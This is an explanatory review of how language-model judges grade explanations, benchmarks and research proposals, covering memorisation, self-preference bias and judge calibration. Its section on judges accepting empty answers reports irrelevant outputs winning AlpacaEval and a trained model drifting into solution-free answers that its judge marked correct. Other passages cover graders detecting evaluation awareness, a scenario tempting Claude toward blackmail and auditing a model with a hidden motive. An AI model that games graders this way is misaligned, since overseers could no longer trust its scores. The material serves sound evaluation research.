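Haklay and colleagues tested reference grading on circuits, sets of connected model parts that carry out particular computations. Most of these parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the best-known example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers traced this ability to 18 heads in six groups. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

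The team took this analysis and five others from the literature. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of each circuit but not their roles. For each part, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments, revised its ideas and wrote a description, using about 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5, as the judge, then matched the agent's description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. A match counted as correct if the human researchers had put the part in the group with that description.

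The agent looked competitive with the experts, although it rarely matched them perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude read one fixed set of experimental results and answered immediately, did about as well. Only the agent could test its ideas on new prompts, but a judge that scores only the final description gives no credit for a better investigation.

Choosing from a short list is also a lenient test. In one task, the model has to track which object is in which box, and 40 of the circuit's 64 heads belong to the same group. A judge that always chose that group would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. The judge can also leave details unchecked. The agent wrote that one name mover head works for people's names but not for companies. The published description does not include this limit, so the judge could match the explanation to "name mover" whether or not the limit is real.

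### Wrong references, remembered answers and good guesses

Some of the reference explanations were doubtful. A published analysis of Pythia-160M calls one head a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The head may follow the pattern more reliably on the prompts in the original study, but an explainer that correctly reported the inconsistency would have lost marks. In the box task, tests on 500 examples found several heads that did not clearly behave as their published labels implied.

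The models had also memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude directly about the circuit behind the "Mary" example, it listed the groups, their roles and the numbers of individual heads. GPT-5 also reproduced the circuit, though it put at least one head in the wrong group. The memorisation was easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude never said it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes.

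To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than about 70 per cent of the mixture, then dropped sharply. Shuffling would not have affected a system working only from memory, so Claude must have used the experiments to some extent. Its steady accuracy when fewer results were shuffled is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been filling gaps from memory or recognising real patterns despite the noise.

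A model can match the reference explanation by guessing, even if it doesn't remember the published answer. Claude did not recognise the published box circuit, but from one example prompt it often guessed a broadly similar mechanism. There may be only a few sensible ways to do such a task, so an informed guess will often resemble the reference. Researchers could measure this by having the same model write descriptions without running any experiments, then having the judge score them as a baseline.

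### Swapping parts instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs neither a judge nor a reference. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change what the model does. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each set between two heads in turn and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move. The distance between the heads is

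distance = ½(√J₁ + √J₂)

where J₁ and J₂ are the Jensen–Shannon divergences for the two swaps. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is 0 if they are identical.

The agent's explanations imply that certain heads belong together. To test a grouping, the researchers calculate a silhouette score for each head:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

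Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.6. A negative value means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for five of the tasks.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass system's groups |
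|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient's name, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the measure detects real structure. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouettes tended to agree better with the experts'. The exception was the Pythia task, where the rank correlation was only 0.03.

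The score does not use the wording of an explanation, so memorised terminology cannot raise it directly. It also cannot show whether the wording is accurate, and swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change it. Two heads might also do the same job in different layers without being interchangeable, if each needs its input in a different form. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

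### What sways a judge

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists earlier studies in which judges favoured longer answers or changed their choice when researchers reordered the candidates. Fluency can also affect a judge's choice when it is irrelevant to the question. In *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) gave a small judge a news article, five summaries and examples of one model's work, then asked which summary that model had written. The judge was right 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. It mostly chose a more fluent summary by Llama 3.

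Urban then added explanations showing which sentences or phrases had most influenced the target model. Accuracy rose to 8.6 per cent at best, within the normal variation between runs. In one case the judge correctly described the target's style as concise and plain, but then attributed that style to Llama's more elaborate summary. The judge was built on a Llama model, so it may have favoured a related model's writing. But when Urban removed the Llama summary, the judge most often chose the one written by a person, so a preference for good writing probably explains much of the result.

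Separating favouritism from a preference for better work requires tasks with known answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that software can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or a program passes a test. They looked only at failed criteria and calculated

self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

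A judge that wrongly passes 15 per cent of its own failures and 10 per cent of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. On the programming tests, most of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed failures but was much more likely to pass its own than other models'. On following instructions, only two judges showed significant self-preference.

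For medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference shifted models' overall scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for communication criteria than for accuracy criteria. Some judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. A panel of judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

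A judge's bias toward its own text can extend to text by other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking the bias to how predictable the judge finds a text, which would lead it to favour text by similar models too. This matters for explanations because the same company's models often both write and grade them. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims by an explainer that began as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6.

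A judge may miss errors in explanations written by a related model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may give high marks to clinical text containing mistakes that its model family routinely misses. Judges can also report flaws that don't exist, so their criticism needs checking as much as their praise.

Some judges barely distinguish good reasoning from bad. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), a judge marked arguments by language models that were debating essays. It gave the maximum mark for grounding in evidence in 93.1 per cent of cases and for quality of justification in 79.3 per cent, even though some arguments described features that the essays did not have. If a laboratory used such marks to choose among explanations, most of the explanations would be tied.

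Studies comparing language models with experts on real rationales are still small. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used language models to judge whether extracted passages justified predictions about human rights cases. The models' agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, with kappas of 0.2 to 0.4. The study used only 30 documents, too few for a reliable estimate, and the models often disagreed about the same document.

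A better test plants a known error and checks whether the judge finds it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) also checks the judge's stated reason. If the judge prefers the correct answer but says only that it is "more accurate", or cites a different error, the reason counts as wrong. The same test would suit explanations. A judge that rejects the explanation "the word 'start'" for being too short has given the right verdict without finding the error.

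### Judges that accepted empty answers

In 2024, language-model judges could give top marks to answers with no relevant content. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a program that gave every instruction the same irrelevant answer, designed around the format of the test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference model's, the program had a win rate of 86.5 per cent after correction for length, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1 per cent of the time, so a judge's good performance against one kind of attack gave little assurance about others.

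A judge can accept answers that contain no solution even when it has the right answer for comparison. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model they were training had begun to write very short answers with no solution in them, and the judge kept marking these correct. They then tried ten answers without solutions on a range of judges. The table gives the share that each judge accepted on one set of general questions.

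| Judge | Average acceptance | Most successful empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger Qwen model accepted far more empty answers than the smaller one. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the prompt helped considerably.

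The judge was retrained on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. Its verdicts still agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.90), so it had not simply become stricter about everything. The ten test answers were not in its training data, but some were of the same general kind. The result shows that developers can close a known gap, but it does not rule out others.

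These judges are now old, and the best of them already rejected nearly all the empty answers on this set. Vague explanations are harder for a judge to detect than empty answers, because they contain real words on the right topic. The test for vague explanations, in which a researcher keeps the description and changes the feature, would reveal which judges accept them.

### Calibrating a judge against people

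Researchers usually check a grader by comparing its grades with their own. For example, in Anthropic's 2026 work on NLAs, one grader read explanations of Claude's activations and decided whether each showed Claude suspecting that it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

This agreement is good evidence that the grader applies the researchers' subtle distinction. They counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness because GPQA is a test for AI models, but not "Indian chemistry exam format", which only describes the material. Other readers might draw the line elsewhere, and the grader's agreement with the researchers cannot show that they drew it in the right place.

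Percentage agreement also depends on the mix of cases, because a judge that gives every case the same label can score well when most cases are alike. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge's safety-risk labels matched the author's in 72.2 per cent of cases. Giving every case the same label would have matched 79.6 per cent, and the judge matched none of the 11 cases the author labelled as risky. Easy cases can also raise agreement. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), two judges agreed reliably on clear-cut answers but were inconsistent on ambiguous ones.

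Small error rates grow when researchers combine grades. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 explanations from each transcript and called the transcript aware if the grader flagged any of them. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 per cent of explanations, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a transcript would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. A sample of 186 is too small to rule out such an error rate, since even finding no false alarms would be compatible with a rate of about 1.6 per cent.

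Ordinary use of Claude provided a better check. This rule flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would be at most about one explanation in 1,200. The rule flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the transcripts contained no stated suspicion.

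None of this shows what Claude believed. The grader reads the explanation, so even a perfect grader will count a suspicion that the explainer invented. The explanations can also miss a suspicion. In a scenario that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the explanations showed it, partly because the 50 sampled tokens covered little of a long response. Even explanations of tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

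A second grader, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the AI auditors' reports on the model with a hidden motive. This grader had a more reliable basis for its marks, because Anthropic knew the correct answer. An earlier rubric gave too little credit to auditors who found the motive in the model's activations instead of its training data. The researchers added a clause to credit such evidence, then adjusted the rubric until the grader matched two people's marks on 22 reports. They then made no further changes to the rubric and graded every run.

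The change corrected a fault, because an auditor who finds the right answer deserves credit regardless of the evidence used. But it also favoured the kind of evidence that NLAs supply, in an experiment meant to show that NLAs help. Freezing the rubric prevented further adjustments in their favour. Agreement on the 22 reports is still weak evidence about new ones, since the researchers had tuned the rubric on them. Even 22 matches out of 22 on new reports would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 13 per cent. Auditors who had neither an NLA nor the training data rarely passed, which suggests that the grader seldom accepted failed reports of that kind. Hand-grading a new set of NLA reports, without knowing the grader's marks, would show whether the grader was equally strict with them.

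### Merit that the text does not show

Research proposals are similarly hard to grade, because their merit depends partly on whether the work would succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave language models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the proposals, so the judges could not simply favour the better writer.

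To get reliable human labels, ten researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent for revised judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77 per cent.

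In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, at 60 per cent. The other models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best.

Two of the models' errors would also matter when grading explanations. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy on the 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent, much closer to the human figure.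 A model judging explanations could similarly favour one that answers the question neatly over one that is true.

A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models had no web search. More effort might improve both the labels and the models' scores. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and did better with more effort.

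Human preferences are also only a proxy for whether research would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published later. Experts who did not know which were AI-written rated the AI proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A judge that relied on presentation would have missed most of the difference in expected success.
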